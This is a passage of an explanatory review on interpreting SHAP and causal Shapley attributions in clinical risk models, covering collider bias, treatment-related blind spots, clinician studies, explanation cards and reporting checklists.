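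The bracket measures how much observing the predictor changes the expected outcome in a context that someone has set. This avoids the bias that comes from holding a collider fixed. If a nurse raised a patient's glucose to 130 with an infusion, the reading would not be evidence about breakfast or diabetes, so learning that the patient ate a large breakfast would no longer lower the estimated probability of diabetes. A predictor with no connection to the outcome except through colliders gets a value of exactly zero.

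The drawback is that the attributions no longer add up to the prediction. Take the patient with a glucose reading of 130 and a 70-gram breakfast. On its own, the reading raises the predicted chance of diabetes from 15% to 17.7%. With carbohydrate set to 70 grams, it lowers the chance from 15% to 5.1%. Glucose's attribution is the average of these changes, −3.6 points, and carbohydrate's is zero, although the prediction is 9.9 points below the base value.

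### The breakfast example under each method

The table compares the methods for a patient who ate 100 grams of carbohydrate before the glucose test. The nonzero values are in log-odds.

| Method | Carbohydrate | Glucose |
|---|---|---|
| Kernel SHAP | −6.4 | Gets credit |
| Causal Shapley | −3.2 | Gets credit |
| Asymmetric Shapley | 0 | Gets credit |
| do-Shapley | 0 | 0 |
| Causal SHAP | Undefined | Undefined |
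| *cc-Shapley* | 0 | Gets credit |

The causal Shapley value for carbohydrate is half of Kernel SHAP's. If the algorithm sets carbohydrate first, glucose rises too, and their effects on the model's output cancel. If it sets glucose first, adding carbohydrate lowers the output by 6.4. Martin and Haufe also found negative values for large breakfasts when they simulated this method.

Asymmetric values avoid the problem because carbohydrate causes glucose and so must be added before glucose, when it gives no information about diabetes. Frye and colleagues suggest the opposite order for explanations in terms of immediate causes, but carbohydrate would then get a negative value again.

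Every do-Shapley value is zero because diabetes raises glucose, not the reverse. Setting a patient's breakfast or glucose reading would leave the chance of diabetes at 15%. The zeros are causally correct, but they do not tell a doctor why the model predicts diabetes. The example also breaks the rule that the outcome must come last in the causal order.

Neither predictor affects diabetes, so each Causal SHAP weight γ is zero divided by zero. Better data would not help, because the formula is undefined when the algorithm learns the correct diagram.

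Asymmetric Shapley and *cc-Shapley* both give sensible answers here, but they differ in other cases. Suppose diabetes raises glucose and high glucose makes people thirsty. The asymmetric value for thirst is zero, because glucose is added first and thirst then adds no information. *cc-Shapley* gives thirst some credit, because it always includes a predictor's association with the outcome when nothing else is known.

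The same term causes a problem when there is a confounder. In a model of gum disease with two predictors, wealth and bookshelves, *cc-Shapley* would give bookshelves half of their association with healthy gums. People with shelves would get a negative attribution for them, even though the causal diagram correctly shows that shelves have no effect on gum disease. For an accurate model, the causal or asymmetric Shapley value of bookshelves would be zero. *cc-Shapley* removes collider bias but still measures association, so its sign does not show whether a predictor is protective.

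### Tests of cc-Shapley

Martin and Haufe tested their approach on 3,000 random linear systems, each with eight predictors and an outcome. For each system, they calculated the coefficient of one predictor alone, with a second predictor observed, and with the second predictor set by intervention. When the second predictor acted mainly as a collider, observing it usually moved the coefficient far from the value calculated for the first predictor alone, while setting it left the coefficient almost unchanged.

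An algorithm learned the diagrams from the simulated data, so the method does not always need an expert's diagram. But the simulated systems were linear, had no hidden common causes and had the kind of noise this algorithm requires. The comparison was also with each predictor's simple association, not its causal effect.

They then used measurements of eight proteins, each recorded at one of three levels, and a published diagram of how the proteins affect one another. The model predicted the level of the protein PKA. Besides the PKC result described earlier, ordinary Shapley values were negative for various cells with high levels of the protein P38. The *cc-Shapley* values were closer to each protein's simple association with PKA, and PKC kept its slightly positive association. A third protein, Jnk, looked similar under both methods. The changes are in the direction the theory predicts, but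 there were no known correct attributions to compare them with.

The method needs a known or learnable causal diagram and assumes that no hidden variable affects two of the recorded ones. It also takes a lot of computation, because the exact formula requires two fitted models for each combination of a predictor and a coalition of the others, and 20 predictors give about 10.5 million combinations. Martin and Haufe mention faster approximations but did not test them.

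### The model's output and the disease

A correct causal explanation of a model's output can still be wrong about the disease. In the breakfast example, the carbohydrate entry lowers the model's output when glucose stays fixed, so the causal Shapley value of −3.2 reasonably describes the model, but it is not evidence about who gets diabetes.

The same gap can exist when the predictors come before the outcome. In the earlier example of a useless drug, the model's only predictor was drug use, so there are no arrows to draw between predictors. The causal Shapley value for a patient on the drug is therefore −10 percentage points, the same as the Kernel SHAP value. This is the true effect of the drug entry on the prediction, but the drug has no effect on survival. To find this out, an analyst would need to add disease severity, which the model omits, and estimate the drug's effect on deaths.

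### Estimating the effect of one treatment

A doctor who wants to know what would lower a patient's risk can ask that directly, starting by choosing one treatment or exposure and what to compare it with. For example, the doctor could ask how starting a particular drug today, compared with not starting it, would change the patient's risk of a stroke over the next five years, rather than asking whether blood pressure matters.

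Without a randomized trial, researchers can analyse existing records as if they were running one. They include only patients who could have received either option and follow them from the time of the treatment decision. They also adjust for factors that influenced both that decision and the outcome.

Brockschmidt, Thies and colleagues (2026), in *ConfoundingSHAP*, list the standard assumptions for such an analysis:

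- Consistency: a patient's recorded outcome is the one that would follow from the treatment they received.
- Positivity: patients of every type have some chance of receiving each option.
- No unmeasured confounding: the recorded variables account for all the common causes of treatment and outcome.

In the useless-drug example, 5% of the mild cases died with the drug and 5% without it, so adjusting for severity correctly shows no effect in mild disease. None of the severe cases received the drug, which violates positivity. The data therefore cannot show how the drug would affect these patients, whichever Shapley calculation is used.

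### Three causal blind spots

Risk models often account poorly for treatment, even before anyone tries to explain their predictions. *The Risks of Risk Assessment* (van Geloven, Keogh and colleagues, 2025) describes three common ways of dealing with treatment in the data and calls the resulting misreadings "causal blind spots".

One approach is to include the treatment as a predictor. PREDICT, a model from New Zealand based on more than 400,000 people, estimates the five-year risk of cardiovascular disease and includes the use of blood pressure drugs. For a 75-year-old woman who smokes, takes these drugs and has a systolic blood pressure of 120, it predicts a risk of 15%. Changing the drug entry to "no" lowers the prediction to 11%. Stopping the drugs would probably not help her. People who take them often have a history of high blood pressure, which raises their risk and is missing from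 the model.

A SHAP explanation of such a model would probably give the drugs a positive attribution for this woman, and would make "not taking blood pressure drugs" look protective for someone else. Selection and mediation can also mislead readers about a treatment or exposure in the model. Van Geloven and colleagues give the obesity paradox and the OpenSAFELY result for smoking as examples.

Another approach is to train the model only on patients who received the treatment, or only on those who did not. If the developers of PREDICT had used only people who were not taking blood pressure drugs, the prediction for the same woman would again have been around 11%. That is the risk for people healthy enough not to need the drugs, so it is too low for her if she stops taking them.

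The problem also occurs when everyone in the data received the treatment. EuroSCORE predicts death after heart surgery, and its data include only people who had the surgery. Its developers suggested that it could help doctors decide whether to operate, but patients surgeons turned down may differ in ways the model does not record. A review of models for patients on ECMO, a machine that adds oxygen to the blood outside the body, found that the data in all 58 studies included only patients who received ECMO. In eleven of these studies, the stated main aim was to help decide which new patients should start it.

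The third approach is to ignore treatment. The model then predicts risk under current care, including the treatments patients usually go on to receive. QRISK3, which British family doctors use when deciding whether to prescribe statins (drugs that lower cholesterol), predicts the ten-year risk of cardiovascular disease. Its developers ignored statins that people started during those ten years. Someone could therefore have a low predicted risk because similar people later took statins, and it would be a mistake to withhold statins for that reason. The asthma rule is another example of this problem.

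If doctors change their treatment decisions because of such a model, its predictions can become less accurate. Van Geloven and colleagues call this the prediction paradox.

### Prediction under interventions

They instead recommend prediction under interventions, which estimates a patient's risk under each treatment option. In the earlier asthma example, these risks are 25% without intensive care and 7.5% with it. A doctor deciding where to treat the patient needs both figures, not the 9.3% risk under current care.

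Knowing the risk with treatment and the risk without it is more useful than knowing only the difference between them. If the risk without treatment is very low, the patient may not need it even if it works. If the risk is very high either way, the patient may prefer to avoid a burdensome treatment.

To develop such a model, researchers first specify the patients, the moment of decision, the treatment options, the outcome and the period over which they predict it. They should use predictors that doctors can measure before treatment starts. The variables needed to adjust for confounding can differ from these predictors. For example, if frailty affected which treatment doctors chose, researchers might adjust for a detailed frailty assessment and then average over frailty so that the finished model does not require it.

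Data from a randomized trial make this easier, because ordinary prediction methods can estimate the risk in each treatment group without adjusting for confounders. But trials are often small and exclude many of the patients doctors see. If participants stop taking a treatment or drop out, estimating the risk under continued treatment still requires causal methods. Researchers sometimes combine trial data with ordinary patient records to cover a wider population.

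Analysts can still apply SHAP to these models, but the meaning of an attribution depends on what the model predicts. Brockschmidt and colleagues distinguish several cases. Attributions explain doctors' and patients' choices when the model predicts who receives treatment, and prognosis when it predicts risk under one treatment option. When the model predicts the treatment's effect, they explain why the effect is larger or smaller for a given patient than on average.

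Suppose age adds 10 points to the risk of death with or without a drug. Age would have a large attribution in the risk models for treated and untreated patients and none in the model of the drug's effect, though researchers might still have to adjust for age to estimate that effect. A negative attribution in the effect model can mean that a characteristic makes the drug lower the risk more. That could help a doctor choose whom to treat, but the characteristic itself may be harmful. For instance, patients with severe disease often benefit most from a drug.

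## How attributions should be read and reported

An accurate attribution can still mislead a reader who reads it as a cause. Researchers have often studied whether clinicians like and understand SHAP values, but less often whether the values improve decisions or lead to mistakes about causes.

### What clinicians make of SHAP values

Watson, Staples and colleagues (2026), in *Interpretability of an FDA-authorized AI/ML sepsis diagnostic tool improved by SHAP values*, tested SHAP values with 15 nurses and 15 other clinicians. The tool, authorized by the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), helps diagnose sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Each clinician completed eight assessments based on real patients' data and saw the tool's screen with and without SHAP values. The values were computed using marginal removal.

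The 30 clinicians interpreted the SHAP values correctly in 235 of 240 assessments (98%). In all 240, they said the values helped them understand how the algorithm produced its result, and all 30 preferred the screen that included them. These results show that clinicians can read such a display, but the primary outcomes were correct interpretation and self-reported understanding, so the results do not show whether clinicians would mistake an attribution for a cause or make better decisions.

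*Causality in Explainable AI*, from CHAI, a British research hub on causality in healthcare AI, describes a mistake that such a test could miss. Suppose low blood pressure contributes most to a patient's predicted risk of sepsis. A clinician can interpret this contribution correctly and then conclude that sepsis lowered the patient's blood pressure. That may be true, but the attribution shows only that the model used the blood pressure reading.

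Researchers could test whether clinicians misread attributions as causal by showing them a high predicted risk of death with a large attribution for low albumin, then asking whether an albumin infusion would lower the patient's risk. A clinician who answers yes because of the attribution has misread it.

Such misreadings appear to happen. *Ethical and Explainable AI in Reusable MLOps Pipelines* (2026) describes a pilot study in which ten cardiologists and internal medicine doctors compared several kinds of explanation. One comment praised a SHAP ranking for highlighting "the most important risk drivers", although a driver of risk is a cause and the ranking covers only predictors. The doctors also saw statements such as "Reducing cholesterol by 40 mg/dL would decrease risk by 15%". Changing a model's cholesterol input can only show how its prediction changes, but the statement sounds like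 a promise about treatment.

In interviews with cardiovascular staff, *Prescribing a dose of transparency* found strong support for SHAP, often because the explanations agreed with clinical experience. One clinician said the importance of NT-proBNP "matches what I would have guessed at first glance". Another did not know what a SHAP value was, though a short explanation usually cleared up such confusion. Some participants also wanted to see normal ranges, which would be useful because a SHAP value compares a patient with the background data, not with healthy people.

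### Trust and accuracy

*Comparison of SHAP and clinician friendly explanations* (2025) reports a controlled study of 63 surgeons and physicians who had prescribed blood products before surgery. They made decisions about short case descriptions before and after seeing a computer's advice, which came alone, with SHAP values or with a clinical explanation. They accepted the advice more readily with the clinical explanation than in either other form. Those who trusted the system more also tended to accept its advice more.

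Greater acceptance improves care only if the advice is right. A persuasive explanation could also lead clinicians to accept bad advice, so a study of acceptance should separately measure whether decisions improved.

In *CHiRPE* (2026), a study of a system that analyses clinical text, clinical experts also preferred explanations in words. They rated plots of symptoms with a short written summary as the most interpretable, above standard SHAP plots of individual words. These ratings do not measure accuracy either.

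The clearest evidence on decision accuracy comes mainly from outside medicine. In *Rethinking XAI Evaluation*, Oliveira e Silva, Jesus and colleagues (2026) compared showing people eight kinds of Shapley value with showing them no explanation. The 37 participants, including professional fraud analysts, completed 3,735 case reviews across five datasets, one on maternal health. None of the explanations made decisions more accurate, but they consistently made participants more confident. Oliveira e Silva and colleagues warn that this could encourage automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a computer's advice.

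They also found that common technical scores, such as those for how faithfully attributions reflect the model, did not predict which explanations people found clear or useful. These scores are therefore no substitute for testing explanations on the people who will use them.

Similarly, in experiments where doctors read medical images, most of the gain in accuracy came from the AI's prediction and little came from adding an explanation. There is little evidence for risk models based on patient records. *Artificial Intelligence Models for Mortality and Outcome Prediction*, a review of models for sepsis in intensive care, found 64 studies that reported an explanation method. Most ranked predictors for the whole model, and few connected the explanations to treatment decisions or to what clinicians did.

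### Should clinicians see attributions at the bedside?

*The false hope of current approaches to explainable artificial intelligence in health care* (Ghassemi, Oakden-Rayner and Beam, 2021) criticizes explanations for individual patients. It describes an "interpretability gap" that "relies on humans to decide what a given explanation might mean" (quoted in Günther, Szabados and colleagues, 2026, *We Need Explanation Cards to Connect Explanation Algorithms to the Real World*). A patient's albumin might get the same attribution of +0.4 whether low albumin is harmful, it marks severe illness, or doctors mostly test patients who look unwell, so the reader has to supply the reason.

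*In humble defence of unexplainable black box prediction models in healthcare* (2026) argues that it is hard not to interpret a model's explanations causally. Clinicians may trust a model because its explanation confirms what they already believe, or reject a good model because the explanation conflicts with clinical knowledge. The paper argues for basing trust instead on validation, which tests predictions on new patients, and on impact studies, which test whether using the model improves decisions.

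A simulation by Carriero, de Hond and colleagues (2025), in *Explainable AI in Healthcare*, shows how both mistakes could happen. In the simulated population, smoking causes hypertension, which causes kidney disease. Age and diabetes also cause kidney disease. Doctors prescribe insulin for diabetes, but insulin has no effect on kidney disease. The researchers trained boosted trees on 20,000 hospital patients, with smoking, hypertension, age and insulin as predictors, but not diabetes.

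The model had an AUC of 0.80 on 100,000 new patients, and its predicted risks matched the observed ones well. But insulin ranked first, with positive attributions for patients who took it, and older patients tended to have negative attributions for age. A clinician who saw these attributions might reject an accurate model because of its attributions for age, or stop prescribing insulin to protect patients' kidneys, which would probably harm patients with diabetes.

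Validation results avoid this problem because clinicians can use them without interpreting each predictor's contribution. For example, *FDA-Authorized AI/ML Tool for Sepsis Prediction* reports an AUC of 0.81 in external validation for a score that, according to MedTech Dive, combines 22 measurements. In the same validation, none of the patients in the low-risk group died in hospital, compared with 1.9%, 8.7% and 18.2% in the medium, high and very high groups.

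Supporters of explanations reply that an accurate model may still rely on the wrong information. In an example from CHAI, a model correctly classified a brain scan as showing cancer, but an explanation tool called ReX showed that it had used the eyeball instead of the tumour. ReX does not use Shapley values, but SHAP can expose similar problems. *Machine Learning–Based Detection of Prophylactic Indication Mentions for Stress-Related Mucosal Disease* used SHAP to audit a program that searches Chinese clinical notes for reasons to give preventive treatment against stress-related damage to the stomach lining. One of the ten top-ranked terms was "meniscus injury", a knee problem, which the researchers marked as a possible artefact.

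Attributions can also help a clinician spot errors in a patient's record. *Predicting onward care needs at admission to reduce discharge delay* recommends using them to identify data that staff should review before making a decision. Suppose someone enters a lactate of 20 instead of 2 for the intubated patient in the intensive care example. The predicted risk of death rises from 15% to 99.7%, and lactate's attribution changes from −0.4 to +7.2 in log-odds. A clinician can use the large attribution to find the entry that needs checking, whether or not lactate causes death.

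Opponents can answer that developers can carry out most audits before clinicians use a model, and that limits on the values staff can enter would catch many typing errors. But those limits would not catch a plausible value from the wrong patient, which a clinician might recognize. Validation can also miss dangers, because accurate predictions under current care could not have revealed that the asthma rule was dangerous.

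CHAI's response to the risk of causal misreading is that clinicians are used to nuance and can judge the usefulness of explanations once they understand the danger. That is plausible, but the sepsis study did not test it. The case for using attributions in audits is therefore stronger than for showing them with every prediction. Showing them at the bedside is easier to defend as a way to check the data than as a list of things to treat.

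### An explanation card for heart disease

Günther and colleagues propose adding an explanation card to each attribution, with extra checks and instructions on what the reader may conclude. The provider, who can run the model as often as necessary, would then be responsible for checking whether an interpretation is valid.

Suppose a doctor uses SHAP to understand a model's prediction of heart disease for a 43-year-old patient, and age has an attribution of −0.22. The doctor might assume that similar patients have similar attributions, that the prediction would rise if this patient were older, and that predictions generally rise with age. Each assumption can be wrong, even if the SHAP calculation is exact.

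The example card gives a prediction score of 0.565, with an explanation that the model classifies patients with positive scores as having heart disease. It then describes a group of similar patients, based on the 50 nearest neighbours in the data. They are men aged 29 to 62 with resting blood pressures of 112 to 160 and cholesterol of 157 to 325 mg/dL, and the card lists other limits as well.

To check stability, the provider plots the attributions of these similar patients for each predictor. An attribution is stable within the group if it stays within a chosen tolerance ε of the patient's own value:

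$$|\phi_j(x)-\phi_j(x_0)| \leq \varepsilon_j$$

Here x₀ is the patient and x is any other patient in the group's range. If the condition holds for every predictor, the model's output can vary by at most the sum of the tolerances, because the attributions add up to the output minus the base value. In one random forest that failed the check, patients of almost the same age had age attributions with opposite signs.

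Stable attributions can still mislead readers about how the model responds. In another example from Günther and colleagues, age attributions rose with age among similar patients, yet the prediction for the patient fell when only age changed. Changing one predictor can also change the attributions of others, which a plot for age does not show.

The card therefore includes a test of the model's response. For each similar patient i, the provider varies age within the group's range and runs the model again. The resulting curve is then shifted so that it passes through that patient's SHAP value:

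$$c_i(z)=f(z,\text{other values}_i)-f(x_i)+\phi_{\text{age}}(x_i)$$

Here z is the new age, and the other values are patient i's. The card shows the highest and lowest of these curves as dotted lines. If the lines are close together, the trend in the SHAP plot roughly matches the model's response. If they are far apart, the reader should not use the plot to judge how a prediction would change at another age.

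The earlier model of age and hypertension would fail this test. Hypertension had negative attributions in both young and old patients, although it raised the model's output in the young. In a group with both, the dotted lines for patients with hypertension would be at −0.36 and +0.41, so a reader of the card would see that the negative sign does not describe every patient's response.

A related theorem connects this test to additive models. If, within a group of patients, the attributions for each of the d predictors have an average variance of at most ε among patients with the same value of that predictor, then an additive model can match the original in that group with a mean squared error of at most d²ε. With ten predictors and ε = 0.0001, the root-mean-square error is at most 0.1. A provider can therefore look for a group of patients in which even a complicated model is nearly additive.

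According to the example's instructions, the SHAP values and their trend line roughly reflect how age affects the prediction, and the dotted lines show the largest and smallest changes in the prediction when age varies. If a model's dotted lines were far apart, the instructions would have to state that the plot does not show how age affects the prediction.

These checks test the second of the five premises needed to call a predictor protective, that an attribution's sign shows how the model would respond. They do not test the later premises about real patients and causes. A simple additive version of the pneumonia model could pass both checks and still have a negative attribution for asthma. A clinical card should therefore also state that attributions describe the model and do not predict the effects of treatment.

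Günther and colleagues have not yet tested whether their cards reduce misinterpretation, and they acknowledge that the SHAP version is fairly technical. They suggest that the cards could help providers meet the transparency requirements of the EU AI Act. The Act will require high-risk systems to be clear enough for professional users to interpret their output, starting in December 2027 for some stand-alone systems and in August 2028 for AI built into certain regulated products.

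### What a study should report

Sarpong and Commey propose a checklist of ten items that researchers should report with any attributions. They illustrate it with a model of credit risk:

| What to report | Credit-risk example |
|---|---|
| Model and output | Boosted trees; probability of default for one applicant |
| Definition and display of predictors | 14 columns of the dataset |
| Background data | 1,000 records from the training data |
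| Removal method | Marginal |
| Coalition strategy | Exact TreeSHAP |
| Axioms satisfied | Efficiency, symmetry, null player, additivity and others |
| Approximation error and randomness | None, because the calculation is exact |
| Sanity check | Attributions change when the model's parameters are random |
| Faithfulness or stability | Infidelity of 0.012 |
| Known problems | Income and debt-to-income ratio have a correlation of 0.71 |

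Infidelity is the average squared difference between the change in output that the attributions imply and the actual change when an analyst alters the inputs. In the example, the calculation is exact only for the chosen background records, so a careful study would also report how much the attributions change with different background records.

The checklist makes an attribution reproducible, but a clinical reader also needs to know where the data came from. *TRIPOD+AI statement* (Collins, Moons and colleagues, 2024) provides a 27-item checklist for studies that develop or evaluate clinical prediction models, including those based on machine learning. Researchers should report who was eligible, what treatments patients received, how staff measured the predictors and outcome, how they handled missing data, how they built the model, and how well it predicts.

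These details help readers judge whether selection, treatment or documentation could explain an attribution's surprising sign. But as Zhang, Xu and Smith (2026) note in *Ten key considerations for developing interpretable risk prediction models*, TRIPOD+AI focuses on complete reporting and does not give a procedure for testing explanations. A study that reports SHAP values therefore needs to cover both the clinical data and the attribution method.

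Zhang and colleagues recommend repeating the SHAP analysis with different random seeds or on 1,000 bootstrap samples, each made by drawing patients at random with replacement. They would fail a model if the ranks of its main predictors changed substantially or if their directions were inconsistent. For a reliable test, analysts should refit the model to each bootstrap sample, because repeating only the SHAP calculation does not show how much the model depends on the particular patients in its training data.

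They also recommend checking whether the main predictors make causal sense, preferably with a causal diagram. This can reveal errors, but an implausible sign should prompt investigation, not automatic rejection of the model. In the kidney model, for example, the negative direction for age conflicts with medical knowledge, yet the model predicts well for hospital patients.

The wording of results needs as much care as the calculations. Sarpong and Commey list three claims from published papers that attributions do not support without further assumptions:

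- A predictor caused the prediction.
- Raising a predictor by one unit would change the prediction by the amount of its attribution.
- A higher-ranked predictor is more important for the underlying phenomenon.

The claim about raising a predictor by one unit can even have the wrong sign, as it would for lactate in the intensive care example.

*Cardiotoxicity of Anthracyclines and HER2‐Targeted Therapies* more carefully describes a predictor with a high SHAP value as "influential for the model, not necessarily causally related to the outcome". But a disclaimer in a paper's methods section does not justify calling a predictor "protective" in the abstract.

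### Checking a surprising negative predictor

The kidney model's finding about age shows how an analyst can investigate an unexpected negative predictor. The data were simulated from a known causal diagram, so readers can see what each check would show.

1. **Check the numbers.** Confirm the scale, the removal method and the background, then repeat the calculation with other background patients. If the method samples coalitions, repeat it with new ones. Carriero and colleagues used TreeSHAP with a background of 5,000 randomly chosen patients from the development data. In a model without interactions, an older background would make older patients' attributions less negative, but attributions would still fall with age.

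2. **Vary the input.** Change age in individual records, keep the other inputs the same and run the model again. If the predictions fall as age rises, the negative trend describes how the model responds. If they do not, there is no need to explain why older patients have lower predictions, because the attributions themselves gave a misleading impression.

3. **Look for interactions.** Repeat the previous check in patients with and without hypertension, and in other relevant groups. If age lowers predictions in one group and raises them in another, report the groups separately. An average could hide a response that matters to many patients.

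4. **Refit the model without suspected mediators or colliders.** Hypertension is a mediator between smoking and kidney disease, so removing it should make smoking more important. It does not lie between age and kidney disease in this diagram, so it should not explain the negative sign for age. A sign that changes after refitting is a clue, but the analyst still needs a causal diagram to interpret it.

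5. **Ask how patients entered the data, what treatment they received and how staff recorded them.** This check finds the answer here. Both older age and kidney disease make hospital admission more likely, so younger patients in hospital are more likely to be there because of kidney disease. Data from the general population would show a higher risk at older ages. In real data, the analyst should also check whether doctors treated or tested older patients differently.

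6. **Pose a causal question only after these checks.** Nobody can assign patients an age, so a question about treatment is more useful, such as whether a particular blood pressure drug lowers the risk of kidney disease. The kidney model's SHAP values could not answer it.

It would be misleading to report the finding as "Older age was protective against kidney disease, as shown by negative SHAP values." If varying the age input confirmed the pattern, a sound report would be "Among hospital patients with suspected kidney disease, the model predicted lower risk at older ages when the other inputs stayed the same. This may reflect who was admitted to hospital, and it does not show that ageing lowers the risk of kidney disease."
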